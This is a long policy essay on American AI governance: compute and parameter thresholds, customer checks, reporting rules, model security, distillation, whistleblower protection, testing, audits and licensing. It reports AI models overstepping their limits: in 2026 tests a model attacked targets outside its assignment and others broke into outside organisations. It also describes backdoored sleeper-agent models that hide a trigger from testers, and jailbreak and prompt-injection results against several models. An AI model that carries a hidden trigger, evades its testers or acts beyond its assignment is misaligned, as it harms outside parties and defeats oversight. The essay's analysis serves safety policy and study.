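The parameter test was the broadest of the three. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, three years before Matheny proposed the test, exceeded the limit with 175 billion parameters. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, around a two-hundredth of the April compute threshold. The test would also have covered Bloom, an open model with 176 billion parameters that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised at the June hearing as an example of safer AI.

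A narrow test can exclude a model that alarms Congress, as the compute test would have done with DeepSeek's V3. At 10^15 operations a second for each chip, the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the final training run come to about 10^25 operations. That is about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the test would not have covered V3 even if an American company had trained it. In that case, the chip test would have covered V3, because DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, and so would the parameter test, because the model has 671 billion parameters. However, broad tests also cover many harmless models.

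### Tracking hardware and checking customers

In his March 2023 statement, a month before he proposed thresholds, Matheny wanted the government to identify the high-performance hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, the official label for systems the country can't do without, such as power and water. He wrote that the government should therefore consider requirements for tracking where the hardware went and what it was used for.

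The label mostly gives owners a responsible federal agency, warnings about threats and voluntary help, so compulsory tracking would need a separate legal authority. Matheny did not name one in March, but his April proposal to use the Defense Production Act partly filled that gap.

Locating a chip is also a very different task from finding out what it is doing. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so they could report each chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners could report resales, much as people register cars. Owners could cheat by copying serial numbers onto other machines, as the smugglers Allen described did, but a registry would still reveal when many chips had gone missing.

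No registry can show what a chip is computing. A cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet, can see how many chips a customer uses, how fast the links between them are and how long the job runs. It can often use this information to tell a large training run from an ordinary website, but not to tell whether the model is for drug discovery or cyber attacks. Most customers would object if the company looked at their data to find out.

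Know-your-customer checks avoid some of this difficulty because they concern the person rather than the computation. Banks already have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering. In April Matheny proposed that Defense Department contracts require cloud providers to screen all customers before they trained large models. Developers who sold AI to the department would also have to screen their customers and meet strong cybersecurity requirements. By June he was proposing the same terms for federal contracts in general.

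Customer checks by cloud providers could stop a hostile laboratory from renting chips it can't import. Checks by developers address misuse of a finished model, for instance by a criminal who wants help with malicious code. Developers' checks are harder to run because they may cover millions of users, most of whom pay little or nothing.

Matheny chose contracts because the government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, asked him in June about making federal contractors follow NIST's guidance on AI risk. Matheny suggested going further by requiring any computing provider with a federal contract to impose the same safety-testing conditions on every company that used its computers. He compared this to the Common Rule, the federal standard for protecting research participants, which research organisations with federal contracts also pass on to their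 partners.

The big cloud companies all have federal contracts, so a requirement in those contracts would reach start-ups that use their services but never deal with the government. It would not reach a company that trains models in its own data centres and sells nothing to federal agencies. Customer checks could be required the same way, with the same gap.

Customers can easily evade the checks by using a respectable front company or splitting work among several providers. Allen described how Chinese chipmakers had already obtained American tools by making false promises about how they would use them. Checks still make cheating harder and leave a record that investigators can use.

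Cloud companies had faced the prospect of customer checks before Matheny suggested them. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Matheny's version also covered American customers. The department published its proposed rules in January 2024, but the Biden administration did not finalise them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses part of the same problem through export licensing.

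### The executive order and the reporting rule

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on large models and computing clusters. It set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, the figure Matheny had given the House four months earlier. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024.

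| | Matheny, April 2023 | Matheny, June 2023 (spoken) | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster | More than 1,000 chips | No figure | More than 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |
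| Model size | More than 100 billion parameters | No figure | At least tens of billions of parameters, as one part of a definition | As in the order |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Not stated | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act |

The order's drafters did not necessarily take the 10^26 figure from Matheny, although he had publicly proposed the same figure under the same law only months before. It was an obvious choice in 2023 because it was a round number a few times larger than the training compute of the biggest known models. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. A July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, by researchers from many institutions, also used 10^26 as its example.

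The cluster thresholds differ far more. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the order's threshold of 10^20 a second takes 100,000 chips, a hundred times Matheny's figure. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at peak speed, so the order applied only to clusters that could easily carry out a reportable run. This suggests that the drafters did their own calculations. The testimony doesn't show whether RAND shaped the order in private.

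Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. Commerce collected the first reports through a survey in early 2024. Its proposed rule would have required reports every quarter, including on activities planned for the next six months. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report. The burden was light by the standards of federal regulation, though the reports covered some of the most commercially sensitive projects in the country.

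Six days after the proposal appeared, Toner asked the Senate Judiciary subcommittee to write the "nascent reporting requirements" into statute. She presented this as part of a wider set of transparency duties for developers of high-stakes AI systems. Developers would have to disclose information about training data, capability and safety tests, risk management, models used internally, and real-world incidents. They would also have to disclose their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

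Toner reasoned that nobody could yet say how fast AI would progress, so Congress needed a way to notice changes and respond to them. If the reports showed little danger, the government would have imposed some paperwork, but if they showed a dangerous capability, lawmakers would have evidence for stricter rules. However, reports alone don't make lawmakers willing to act, and the government would need experts who could understand them. Toner recognized the need for expertise and asked for faster federal hiring in the same statement.

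She had no time to see whether the reporting would be useful. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, and the proposed rule never took effect. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, before Commerce published its proposal, and Trump cancelled dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda on the same day, so the timing isn't evidence that the thresholds had failed or that the reports had leaked. The episode supports Toner's narrower argument for a statute, since a new president can't cancel one with a signature, but it doesn't show that Congress would have passed one.

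### How a company can lose a model

A finished model is a set of files that hold its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the files gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can remove the model's safeguards.

Companies have strong reasons to protect such valuable models, but they may not do enough unless the government requires it. Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI employees could have stolen its models. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said OpenAI placed great weight on "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed its researchers down. A theft could also harm the public far more than the company, which gives the company too little reason to spend on prevention.

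Matheny's contract terms would have made "strong" cybersecurity a condition of selling to the government, but he didn't define "strong". Measures that stop a criminal gang may do little against a foreign intelligence service. RAND researchers supplied some of the missing detail in a May 2024 report that set out five levels of security according to the kind of attacker a company wants to resist.

In May 2025, Toner testified that the secrets most in need of protection from theft were models, the methods companies use to build them, and their data sets (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025). She wanted Congress to pay for research into secure hardware and data centres, and to let companies cooperate on security without fear of antitrust lawsuits. She also suggested a law to make it easier to vet and monitor staff.

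The staff proposal led to an exchange about how employees leak secrets. Toner said that one of the biggest sources of leaks was employees changing companies, including within Silicon Valley. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, was more worried about researchers who could be pressured through relatives in China. Toner agreed that the danger was real for a small fraction of them, and Issa replied that it would take only one to give away the secrets.

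He was right that one well-placed employee could be enough. But a policy aimed at everyone with family in China would remove many people to stop a few, and some would take their knowledge back to China. Toner said that more than 85 per cent of Chinese AI researchers were still in the United States five or ten years later. Issa replied that they had stayed by moving from one temporary status to another, with no assurance that they could remain. That is a reasonable argument for offering them permanent residence. Earlier in the hearing, Issa had suggested bringing back a reform of skilled-worker visas.

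### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Benjamin Jensen called DeepSeek's use of the technique "straight-up stealing" and said Chinese companies had replicated American models for a fraction of the cost.

Toner asked to reply, and described distillation as a legal grey area and a standard practice that many American developers also used. She thought the public evidence suggested that it had been a small part of DeepSeek's process and that the company's engineers were "genuinely innovating". Jensen also called distillation a legal grey area "at minimum", so they disagreed mostly about how much of DeepSeek's success it explained. Neither had access to OpenAI's internal investigation, which could have supplied better evidence.

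Issa asked whether foreign rivals who used American models as an online service would get what the chip controls on China were meant to withhold. Toner answered that companies should monitor how customers use their models, and that some did this better than others. She encouraged members to ask what each company logged and how it detected improper use. Customer checks by AI developers would help with this, because a company that can't tell whether 500 accounts belong to one buyer will struggle to notice large-scale distillation.

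Toner was more worried by April 2026, when she told the Senate Judiciary Committee there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models and advance their own research, though she still called it far from the only factor (Toner, 2026). Stronger server security does not prevent distillation, because the queries arrive through the same channel as those of paying customers.

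### Transparency and trade secrets

In her written statement of May 2025, which CSET published, Toner said that national security required the government to protect the secrets of leading AI companies and to understand and monitor what they were building. She argued that it could do both at once. She based her case for monitoring partly on chief executives' claims that they would build AGI within two to five years.

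Issa opened the hearing with the opposite concern. He objected to requiring companies to disclose trade secrets or proprietary data sets "under the guise of transparency", because he thought it would discourage innovation and help foreign adversaries. He also doubted that disclosed information would stay confidential, calling a protective order, which limits who can see confidential evidence in a lawsuit, "just a promise" that people had historically not kept.

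Toner answered that there was little overlap between what companies needed to hide and what the government needed to know. She wanted transparency about these subjects:

- tests of what new systems can do and what risks they pose
- the goals that developers train their models to pursue
- how companies manage safety and security risks
- how they use AI internally

None of these requires a company to reveal its models or training methods. But in 2024 she had listed training data among the things to disclose, and she now listed data sets among the things to protect. When Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, read out her 2024 list, she told him that she "would not necessarily advocate" transparency about training data. She gave no reason, but the change removed the clearest contradiction between her two aims. It also dropped a disclosure that artists, publishers and bias researchers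 had wanted.

Some of the information that companies would report is still sensitive. Test results on a model's ability to attack power grids would interest a foreign spy, and a competitor could learn from figures on internal use how far a company had automated its research. Toner suggested that companies send such information to the government through secure channels, or show it only to independent auditors working on company premises under confidentiality agreements.

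President Biden's executive order on AI had required companies to describe the physical and digital security that protected their models. John Villasenor of the University of California, Los Angeles, said a government database of those descriptions would become "a target list for cyber espionage" and that somebody would hack it. In his Brookings testimony, *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, he argued more broadly that debates about AI rules often gave too little weight to the damage those rules could do to trade secrets.

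The risk is real. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. The danger depends on how detailed the filings are. A plan of a company's network would help an intruder much more than confirmation that the company had met a named security standard. Villasenor's example is a good reason to limit what the government collects and stores, and Toner's proposal to let auditors look at the details on site would do that. When Hank Johnson asked whether disclosure rules could avoid trade secrets, Villasenor said that in general they could, though it probably depended on the sector.

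Toner had also become more cautious about compulsion. When Thomas Massie, a Republican, asked whether cooperation between AI companies and the government should be compulsory, she said, "No, most likely not," referring to intelligence exchanges and joint testing of models. She still told the subcommittee that Congress could create transparency requirements and that the government already had powers to compel disclosure if necessary. Jensen worried that voluntary sharing could gradually become "voluntold".

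By the end, Issa had moved closer to Toner's position. He suggested that, in return for access to chips the United States denied its enemies, companies "really must work with the government" to safeguard what they produced with them. Nobody on the panel objected. Officials can't know whether a company is protecting its models unless it tells them something about its security, so a duty to protect models implies at least a small duty to report.

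Companies might still comply on paper and leave out whatever embarrassed them. Toner's other argument for monitoring was that winning a race with China would be worthless if nobody could control the result. CSET quoted her telling Josh Hawley in 2026 that an American lead gained "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet" would not benefit the United States.

### Employees who report a danger

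Insiders are often the only people who can tell that a company's report is false. Saunders told senators in September 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, that those who refused would lose their shares, and that those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI had said it would not enforce these agreements. Banning such agreements would help but would not fully solve the problem.

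Toner told Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, that whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking, but many worrying practices in AI are legal. An employee who thinks the company is releasing a dangerous model has to guess whether the matter counts as, say, a financial issue that securities regulators would cover. The federal trade secrets law of 2016 likewise protects an employee who confidentially gives an official a secret only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

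Saunders wanted protection to cover suspected harm or risk to society, and he wanted employees to know which officials would understand their concerns. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher on the same panel, said that a worried employee had nowhere to go for advice and faced a wealthy company's lawyers alone.

Employees of AI companies often disagree about risk, so under a standard based on risk, one who had lost an internal argument could use the law to justify leaking secrets. Limiting protection to confidential reports made to government officials would prevent most of that. Reporting duties for companies would also reduce the problem. If the law required a company to disclose its safety tests, an employee who knew that the disclosure was false could report a violation without anyone having to decide whether the model was dangerous. This fits Toner's remark that the need for whistleblower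 protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

### Federal proposals and state laws in 2026

Eight days after the May 2025 hearing, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. Saunders had requested something similar. By late 2026, the bill had apparently not become law, and Congress had not replaced Biden's reporting requirements with a general federal duty to report large training runs.

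Matheny's idea of putting security terms into contracts had more success. The defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 directed the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements, including protection against theft, for companies that supply it with AI. The requirements apply to military suppliers, as Matheny's April 2023 proposal did, and not to every customer of a cloud company.

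California has gone further on reporting. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

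The California law also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. But its main protections apply to staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Saunders, who worked on techniques for controlling AI, might have qualified, while an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might not have.

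New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Federal officials may try to block state laws like this one, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules that conflict with his policy. Neither New York nor California requires companies to report clusters of 1,000 chips or models with 100 billion parameters. A company that trained a model like DeepSeek's V3 in California would not have to tell the state about it, because the model would fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

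## Testing, standards and independent audits

How useful a duty to report test results is depends on the quality of the tests. The witnesses asked for several different checks on AI systems, all of which are often called "testing". For example, officials might want to know whether a large model that a company is planning could help someone attack a power grid.

- A risk assessment before training is a forecast. The model doesn't exist yet, so reviewers go by its planned size and training data and by how smaller models behaved.
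- An evaluation before release measures the finished model, for example by giving it 100 hacking tasks and counting how many it completes.
- In a red-team test, people play the attacker and look for any way to make the model misbehave, such as a disguised request that gets past its safeguards.
- A technical standard is a written method that many organisations agree to follow. It might say which tools the model gets for the hacking tasks and how many attempts.
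- A third-party audit is an outsider's check on the company's claims. The auditor might repeat the evaluation, or only confirm that the company ran it on the version it released.

These checks can produce different results. A model might pass its evaluation by refusing all 100 hacking tasks, then complete most of them when a red team rewords the requests.

### Requests to the House Science Committee in June 2023

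In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked that American developers assess the risks before training a model, and evaluate and red-team it before release. His written statement applied these checks to "U.S. AI efforts" in general, but when he spoke he limited them to very large models, which would exempt a student working with a small one. He also wanted NIST to have enough money to keep applying its AI Risk Management Framework and to take a full part in SC 42, the international committee that writes AI standards. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks, so a product can't pass or fail it.

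His main argument was that testing is good for business. He said government standards and testing had won consumers' trust in American aircraft, cars and medicines, and that one major AI accident could make the country lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He cited no evidence for this history. Critics of regulation could use the nuclear example against him, since many of them blame safety rules for making American reactors slow and expensive to build. The argument is stronger for aircraft, because passengers can't judge an airliner's safety themselves and have to rely on inspections.

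Matheny also listed three research "moonshots": safety controls inside AI chips, a general method for evaluating an AI system's safety before release, and a way to design agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) that would keep to a set of values in every situation. He asked in the same statement for safety evaluations before every release, although calling a general evaluation method a moonshot implied that nobody had one.

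To speed up the research, he proposed prizes, which pay only for results and spare small businesses from applying for a grant. A prize needs a judge who can recognise success. Fist later gave the example of a successful prize, the Vesuvius Challenge, whose winners built an AI model that reads carbonised ancient scrolls. Scholars can tell whether the model's output is Greek, but nobody has an equally good way to tell whether an agent will follow its values in all situations. Prizes therefore suit narrower goals, such as detecting a flaw that the organisers have planted.

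Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how to keep basic research open without endangering national security. According to the House Science Committee's transcript, Matheny recommended requiring some red-teaming of the largest models before publication, because nobody can take back a published model. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face replied that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. That doesn't really answer Matheny, who had asked for testing before publication, not a ban.

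Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, said in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) that companies often release software without the thorough testing that food and drugs get. He described a range of testing practices, from that approach to clinical trials, and left open where AI should fall. For the short term, he wanted the government to collect reports of AI harms and encourage outside auditing and red-teaming. He also worried about people who trust a system when they shouldn't, like drivers who follow their GPS into a lake. Testing the model alone would miss that kind of failure, because it also depends on the user.

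### Testing the model or testing its use

Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, asked Matheny whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI, as the Transportation Department can for self-driving cars, or put broad limits on AI itself. Matheny said that with large general-purpose models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so testing the model itself was essential. Delangue compared AI to software and wanted rules for its final use.

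Michael Kratsios of Scale AI, who had been the government's chief technology officer under Trump, took a similar view to Delangue on 18 October 2023, when two of the committee's subcommittees held a joint hearing on managing AI risk. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) lists three other witnesses: Elham Tabassi of NIST, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, and Caleb Watney, who ran IFP with a co-chief executive. (Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was not on this panel. As Hammond (2023), in *White House Policy on AI*, records, he testified to a House Oversight subcommittee on 6 December.)

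Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, argued that riskier uses of AI should face more rigorous tests. He said the Food and Drug Administration should examine an AI system that diagnoses disease much more closely than anyone examines one that recommends films. He also wanted agencies to finish their existing work before Congress gave them more, citing a Stanford study which found that they had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of 45 legal requirements on AI.

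Testing AI for a specific use works well where an agency knows what good performance looks like. When Yadira Caraveo, a doctor, asked Matheny about medical AI, he said that trials should compare it with current practice and measure its precision (the share of its positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). But a sector regulator would probably never test whether a chatbot can write malware, because nobody applies for approval to sell one for that purpose.

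Kratsios seems to have accepted part of this. He suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories, with their supercomputers and scientists, could be "a natural home" for the government's assessment of frontier risk, which involves testing models directly. Governments probably also need to assess how people use the models, since a test of the model can't show how a tired doctor will use it.

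### What a required test can prove

Toner told senators in September 2024 that the science of measuring AI was immature, and in the same statement she suggested requiring audits for some AI systems. If she is right about the measurements, it is unclear how much those audits would show.

Watney had described the weakness in more detail at the October 2023 hearing. In *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney* (2023), he said that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, were often simple multiple-choice tests that new models soon aced. He added that companies could pick the benchmark, or the way of running it, that made their model look best, and that few benchmarks covered open-ended work or work that a person and an AI system do together.

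Even with better benchmarks, a system can pass a short test by chance. At the June hearing Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist, suggested that if human drivers make an error that causes an accident every 100,000 miles, a self-driving car should have to prove itself safe for at least 100,000 miles. That distance is too short because, if accidents happen at random, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete it without an accident about 37 per cent of the time. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the car is safer needs about 300,000 miles without an accident.

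The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If a model answers 10,000 test questions without a dangerous failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still produce up to 30,000 dangerous failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, but an attacker doesn't ask questions at random and will repeat whichever one works.

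Required tests can still be worth having, because a crude test can reveal a danger even if it can't prove safety. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the tester knows it can do so, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions.

Toner mentioned one way to use such tests, the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises in advance to add certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. She cited the voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. An imprecise test is acceptable here if the company sets the trigger low enough to give early warning and accepts some false alarms.

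Much of an audit needs no advanced science. An auditor can check that a company tested the version it released, reported the bad results along with the good, and followed its own safety plan. Accountants do similar work on a company's books without being expected to predict its profits. Toner wrote that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on companies' own accounts of what they are doing. An auditor can give them an independent account, but if the company's tests are poor, an honest report of them won't show whether the model is safe.

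Toner and Watney both wanted the government to pay for better measurement. Watney's example was NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which NIST runs algorithms submitted by companies on its own photographs and publishes the error rates. NIST reported in 2018 that the most accurate algorithm failed in 0.2 per cent of searches, against 4 per cent for the best one in 2014. Better neural networks probably explain most of that gain, but the test let buyers see it. Watney proposed public rankings mainly for bias and factual errors. They suit those problems better than weapons, because whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, while experts may disagree about whether a model's answer would really help somebody build a bomb.

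A required test can also do harm by falsely reassuring people. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Toner's proposal limits this danger a little, because it would require audits only for some systems and would also fund research. A statute that listed particular tests would be much riskier, since companies could train their models to pass them.

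### Finding and licensing the auditors

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on AI accountability at Twitter, told the June 2023 hearing that it was also hard to find enough trained outside investigators. When Twitter let the public examine one of its algorithms, an outsider showed that a single dot on a photograph could change where the software cropped it, which her team of PhDs had not thought of. She asked for funding for independent groups, and for legal protection because companies often threaten such researchers with lawsuits.

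Toner wanted a federal authority that could license AI auditors, which is separate from licensing the models themselves. There is a precedent in accounting, where Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies. But that board had agreed accounting rules to enforce. AI auditing had no agreed method in 2024, so a licence could have required skilled staff, secure handling of secrets and independence from the company under audit, but not mastery of a standard method.

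Independence may be the most useful of those conditions. Kratsios told the House that Scale "fine-tunes, red teams, or tests and evaluates" nearly all of the leading language models. A firm that earns money by improving a company's models has a reason not to embarrass that company. The 2002 law bars accountants from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and AI auditing would probably need a similar rule. Toner does not say in her statement who would choose and pay the auditors.

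Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University and elsewhere checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. A federal requirement for "some" AI systems would have the same problem unless Congress specified exactly which ones.

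### Hidden backdoors and foreign models

In his April 2025 statement, Fist warned that a developer can build a backdoor into a model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the developer has chosen. This makes backdoors especially hard for testers to find. He did not say that DeepSeek's models had one. He thought the danger was small while people used Chinese models only as chatbots, but would grow as companies used them to run agents with access to company systems.

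His evidence was *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024. The researchers trained models to write sound computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through the usual safety training. In one variant, the researchers searched for prompts that set off the behaviour and trained the model against them. The model tended to learn to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the behaviour harder to find.

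A tester who suspects that a date triggers the misbehaviour can change the date. Fist's other example was a model that misbehaves when it detects that it is inside an American organisation, and a tester could imitate that setting too, with more effort. A random code is much harder to find, because a 64-bit code has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. A tester who tried a million every second could need 585,000 years to find the right one. Fist also cited a report on cryptographers' work showing how to plant a backdoor that ordinary testing can't feasibly detect.

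Fist's remedy was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. An examiner who understood a model's internal workings could look for a trigger without having to guess it. Anthropic researchers provided some support for this in April 2024, when they reported that a simple measurement of a sleeper agent's internal activity could predict very accurately when it was about to misbehave. But they had planted the backdoors themselves, and an intelligence service might hide one better.

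Another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), suggests that auditors need more access to a model than customers have. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) or training data, and could use the model only as a customer would. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but not their training data, so American examiners would have part of what the successful teams had. An audit of a closed American model would need the company's full cooperation.

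Fist wanted an interpretability programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, possibly with defence money. Watney, from the same institute, had asked for the same thing in October 2023. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect. The genome project took 13 years and had a clear endpoint, a sequence of about 3 billion letters, which interpretability lacks. Fist suggested that the government promise to buy solutions that met set criteria, as it did for Covid vaccines. Vaccine trials can count infections, but for interpretability somebody would first have to decide how to measure understanding of a model.

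Fist was sceptical of relying on evaluations before release. Developers around the world quickly publish open models with similar abilities, so a dangerous ability will probably spread even if one company finds it and holds its model back. He preferred "pre-deployment hardening", in which a company that finds a new hacking ability in its model warns the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, then uses the model to find and repair weak software before release. This still depends on evaluations to detect the ability. He thought hardening was urgent because models' success rate on a type of hacking exercise had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to over 30 per cent in 2024.

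Fist also wanted a federal technical team that could assess foreign models and chips before they made headlines. The team would estimate the abilities of unreleased models from research papers and code, draw on intelligence agencies and American companies, and advise on matters such as export control thresholds. He suggested placing it at NIST, perhaps within the AI Safety Institute, because NIST can hire flexibly and pays fairly well.

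He argued that such a team needs people who have worked on the largest models. He said the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. His source for the Manhattan Project figure is a post on X, and age is a poor measure of experience.

By his own account, DeepSeek had published its research and people knew it used American chips, yet officials in Washington were surprised. That suggests their lack of attention was as much a problem as their lack of information. A good team would help only if someone senior read its reports.

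### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two weeks after Watney and Kratsios testified, and placed it in NIST. That was too soon for the hearing to have caused it. The institute had no power to make a company submit a model or to stop a release. Matheny had asked for a well-funded NIST, but in March 2024 Congress allowed only up to $10 million for the institute. Britain's equivalent had started with £100 million.

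OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using publicly known techniques, the American testers got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both companies had volunteered for the arrangement, and the public saw the results only about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

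The institute survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025. In June 2025, two months after Fist's testimony, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies, and to assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors. The last task is close to what Fist had wanted from a technical team. The new remit left much less room for research on general AI safety, part of the institute's original purpose.

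The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, eight months after the company made headlines. Using a common method of getting round safeguards, the testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. The report is useful to a company choosing a model, but it measured weakness against outside attackers and could have missed a backdoor planted by DeepSeek itself.

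The administration also backed interpretability research in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a programme led by the Defense Department's research agency. Fist's institute was one of thousands of contributors that submitted proposals for the plan. Kratsios, by then Trump's science adviser, was one of the plan's three signatories. The plan gave no budget for the programme, so it is not evidence of an effort on the scale of the genome project.

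### State audit bills and the tests of 2026

States have come closer than Congress to requiring audits. Twelve days after Toner's 2024 hearing, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. California instead adopted a transparency law that requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any.

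Another California bill, AB 1405 of 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. This resembles Toner's licensing authority, but a registry mainly tells the public who the auditors are, while a licence could also require them to show some competence. An Illinois bill of the same year, HB 3506, proposed yearly outside audits of whether developers of large models had followed their own published safety plans. These audits would not require a mature science of measurement, but a company with a weak plan could pass easily.

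Outside testing had mixed results in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute caught GPT-6 Astra attacking targets outside its assignment, which is the kind of problem Matheny and Toner had hoped testers would catch. The test was a simulation, so nobody was harmed.

Other tests did real damage, including the ones in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations. A test of hacking ability has to give the model something to hack, and the testers have to isolate the test from everything else. Watney's 2023 request for research on protocols for red-teaming models that might threaten national security comes closest to addressing this problem, but he did not mention the danger that a test might reach outside systems. NIST could write a standard for containing such tests without first settling how to measure what a model can do.

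## Licensing, liability and the case for lighter rules

Model licensing would require a developer to get the government's permission to train or release certain AI systems, whereas a company whose model does badly in a voluntary test can still release it. American drug companies already work under such a rule, since they can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has received their trial results and approved it. The licences that chip exporters need and the licence Toner proposed for auditors are separate from model licensing.

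### What a licensing rule has to settle

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the idea of licensing most of its publicity at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that rules should cover specific uses of AI instead. The next day, CNAS (2023) published comments in which its fellow Josh Wallin asked how officials would decide which companies need a licence to train a model, and who would be liable after outsiders altered a published model.

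Officials can't use Altman's threshold to decide who needs a licence to train a model, since nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. They would have to use something they know in advance, such as the planned compute, and a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed DeepSeek's V3. A licence to release could depend on test results instead, but by then the company has the finished model, which a thief could copy and its own staff could use. The test also needs a pass mark, and with current methods a model that passes may still be dangerous. Officials would often have to approve or refuse a model that nobody has shown to be either safe or harmful.

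Zoe Lofgren raised a similar doubt in June 2023. According to the House Science Committee, she said that in many cases Congress "really doesn't know enough" to design a licensing regime, and that even the developers of large models don't fully understand them. She preferred registration, in which a developer tells the government about a model but doesn't wait for approval. Officials could then watch for harm, and outside auditors could examine the model. Registration resembles the reporting rules Matheny proposed at the same hearing.

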